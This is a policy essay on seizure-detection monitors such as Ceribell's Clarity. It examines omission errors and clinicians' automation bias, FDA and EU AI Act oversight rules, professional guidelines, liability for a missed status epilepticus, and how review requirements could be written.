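In a table of risks in its 2023 application to the FDA, Ceribell rated the harm from a missed case of status epilepticus as high but the overall risk as low, for two reasons. First, the monitor had detected all ten cases in its test, although with so few cases its true sensitivity could be as low as 72%. Second, a patient whose seizures the monitor missed would be "no worse off" than without it, because the doctor could still treat on clinical grounds and a neurologist would still read the EEG, potentially 12 to 24 hours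 later.

The second reason holds only if seeing "not detected" does not affect the doctor's decision to treat. Suppose, with invented figures, that doctors without the monitor would promptly treat 50 of 100 patients in status epilepticus. The monitor detects 90 of the 100, and doctors treat all of those. If they still treat half of the ten missed patients on suspicion, the total rises to 95 and the company is right that nobody has lost out. If they take "not detected" to rule out status epilepticus and treat none of the ten, the total is 90. That is still 40 more than without the monitor, but five patients have lost treatment they would otherwise have received.

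Those five would be victims of omission errors, which the FDA describes in its 2026 guidance. Ceribell's risk table covers false alarms, missed cases, malfunction and misuse, but not the risk that a clinician becomes less watchful because the monitor is silent. Elsewhere in the application, the company warned that the absence of a detection does not rule out seizures, but the application contains no test of whether such a warning changes what a tired doctor does overnight.

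### A scale in place of a line

The FDA has begun to consider a framework that would fit this problem better. In August 2026 it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that the agency says is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that the paper places each function of a device on two scales. The first runs from giving information, to directing someone to act, to acting under supervision, to acting alone. The second measures how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output.

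The paper's scales suit seizure monitoring well, although the paper concerns generative AI, such as language models, and Clarity is not generative. A burden trend gives information, while an alert to call the neurologist directs a nurse's action, though a wrong call does little harm. Software that started an anaesthetic infusion by itself would be at the far end of both scales. By Innolitics' account, the FDA would also judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make it less directive. On that reasoning, labelling a red display "one input" would not make it less of an instruction to a doctor who has nothing else to rely on.

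### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

European lawmakers put automation bias into binding law. Article 14 of the AI Act concerns human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a class that includes AI medical devices which need an outside body's assessment before sale. A seizure detector would almost certainly be one. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires the maker to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. "As appropriate and proportionate", the people who oversee it must be able to:

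- understand its capacities and limits and monitor how it is working
- remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output
- interpret that output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

These powers are much more useful against a false alarm than against a missed seizure. A doctor can override a false alarm by not acting on it. When the monitor misses a seizure, stopping it does not help, and someone has to suspect the seizure and read the trace to override the display. Article 14 does not oblige anyone to do so.

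Awareness also gives only modest protection. The physicians in Qazi's trial did worse when the advice contained errors, despite their training in AI. Article 13 may help more in practice because it requires instructions that state the system's accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce it and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of patients. A hospital could use this information to decide that staff should not take reassurance from a green display when monitoring a cardiac-arrest survivor.

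The Act does require human review before action for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Lawmakers did not write a similar rule for medical devices, perhaps because waiting for two experts could kill a patient.

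None of these duties applies to seizure detectors yet. They were due to take effect for medical devices by August 2, 2027, but in July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, partly because the technical standards that manufacturers need were late. The new date is August 2, 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

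The duties may be weaker by the time they take effect. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reports that the industry lobbied unsuccessfully to have them applied only through existing medical device law. But the amendment lets the European Commission limit particular requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection. It also softens a duty on hospitals and other users, who previously had to ensure that staff understood AI well enough and must now take measures to support that understanding.

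A separate proposal could go further. According to Osborne Clarke, the Commission proposed in December 2025 to move medical devices to a part of the Act where its rules would apply to them only to a limited extent. The Parliament's public health committee has since approved a version of the wider reform that keeps most of the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026. If the final law includes the move, Article 14 may never apply directly to a seizure detector.

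### What the professional societies advise

Professional societies write for clinicians, so they are freer than regulators to specify who should read an EEG. They have long held that automated analysis belongs alongside expert reading. In 1997 the American Academy of Neurology and the American Clinical Neurophysiology Society advised that only physicians highly skilled in clinical EEG should use advanced computer analysis, and only together with the traditional trace. The neurophysiology society's 2015 consensus statement on critical care EEG also treated computer-processed trends as an addition to the raw recording. Both documents are older than point-of-care detectors, which hospitals buy for staff who are not highly skilled in clinical EEG.

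The International League Against Epilepsy and the International Federation of Clinical Neurophysiology were more accepting of automation in a joint 2021 guideline on wearable detectors. They recommended clinically validated devices for detecting tonic-clonic seizures, which convulse the whole body, especially when patients are unsupervised and an alarm could bring rapid help. For other types of seizure, they advised against clinical use of the devices then available. Both recommendations were weak, a formal grade meaning that the right choice may differ between patients, and it was uncertain whether the alarms improved patients' lives.

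Under this guideline, an alarm can summon help without expert review. That is reasonable for convulsions, because the relative who responds can see at once whether the alarm was right. A nurse who answers an alert for a nonconvulsive seizure usually cannot tell by looking at the patient, so the guideline does not set a precedent for acting on such an alert without an EEG reading.

### Who answers for a missed seizure?

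Suppose the monitor shows "not detected" all night for the man who has not woken. The neurologist reads the recording at eight in the morning, finds six hours of status epilepticus, and the man is left with lasting brain damage. Everyone involved can offer a defence. The company warned that the absence of a detection does not rule out seizures. The emergency doctor followed the hospital's protocol, the neurologist read the EEG by the agreed time, and the hospital had no one else to read it.

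In American negligence law, his family would generally have to show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. The doctor risks liability if a reasonable colleague would have called for help when the man stayed unconscious, whatever the display showed. The hospital may be at greater risk because it chose the software, wrote the protocol and set the reading schedule. Causation would be hard to prove against any defendant, because the stroke or infection that set off the seizures might have done the damage, and the evidence that delay worsens outcomes is observational.

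The family could also sue Ceribell. The FDA cleared the monitor as substantially equivalent to an earlier device, and since a 1996 Supreme Court decision, *Medtronic v. Lohr*, such clearance has generally not shielded a maker from claims under state law. Full premarket approval, which NeuroPace's implanted stimulator has, bars many such claims under a 2008 decision, *Riegel v. Medtronic*. The maker of an implant that treats seizures by itself therefore has more legal protection than the maker of a monitor that only informs a doctor. The usual justification is that the FDA examines a device much more closely for approval than for clearance. The family would still find it difficult to win against Ceribell, because every detector misses some seizures and they would have to show a defect or an inadequate warning.

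New EU product liability rules, due to cover products sold after December 9, 2026, explicitly treat software as a product. They also let courts presume a defect or a causal link in some cases too technically complex for the injured person to prove. A more radical proposal, in the 2021 ethics paper on no-fault compensation, is to compensate patients without asking who was to blame. That would spare the man's family a long dispute over what the doctor should have noticed, but the hospital would need another reason to investigate why nobody looked at the trace.

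Better records would help under any of these systems. Article 12 of the AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically. If the log also showed when someone opened the trace, a court could distinguish a doctor who looked and was unsure from one who never looked.

### Does a review rule change behaviour?

US regulation already has something like a universal review rule. According to RegDataLab's *510(k) K223504*, the FDA's product category for both Ceribell products describes software that marks possible seizures, with "all output subject to verification by qualified user". The description sets no deadline for verification and does not define a qualified user.

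Taken literally, the rule also covers recordings with no alert, because "not detected" is one of the monitor's two outputs. Reading all 561 recordings in which Clarity gave Alsherbini's team no alert would take about 46 hours at the usual speed, if each lasted the median time. That is manageable over several months and three hospital systems, but a reading protects the patient only if it happens that night. A hospital that reads everything the next morning has verified all the output without helping the man in the example.

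A rule this loose mostly assigns blame. If the doctor accepts a wrong display, the company can reply that a qualified user should have verified it, even if the company knew that the user could not read an EEG. In the Swedish ECG study, doctors who had recorded their own interpretation still often accepted the computer's mistake, so a signature showed that someone had taken responsibility but did not show that they had checked.

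The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability among the likely influences on automation bias. A doctor who expects to be held responsible for a missed seizure may check more carefully, or may treat whenever the display is red to be safe, which would increase sedation without more careful review. Researchers have not compared seizure units with and without a legal duty to review, so the size of either effect is unknown.

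A narrower rule would be more likely to change what happens at night. It would name the action that must wait, the person who must read the trace and the time allowed. One example is "No anaesthetic coma until an expert has confirmed the seizure on the EEG", which an inspector could check against the records. Another is "an expert reads the EEG within an hour if the patient has not woken, whatever the display shows". To comply with either, a hospital would have to pay for someone to be on call or join a network of remote readers, because a signature the next morning would not be enough.

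Some small hospitals could do neither. If the rule applied only to hospitals that use detection software, these small ones might give up the headband and go back to judging by eye, which proved unreliable in the DECIDE study. A regulator that wanted timely review would therefore have to let them keep the monitor for deciding whom to transfer, but forbid them to treat a green display as a reason not to call anyone.
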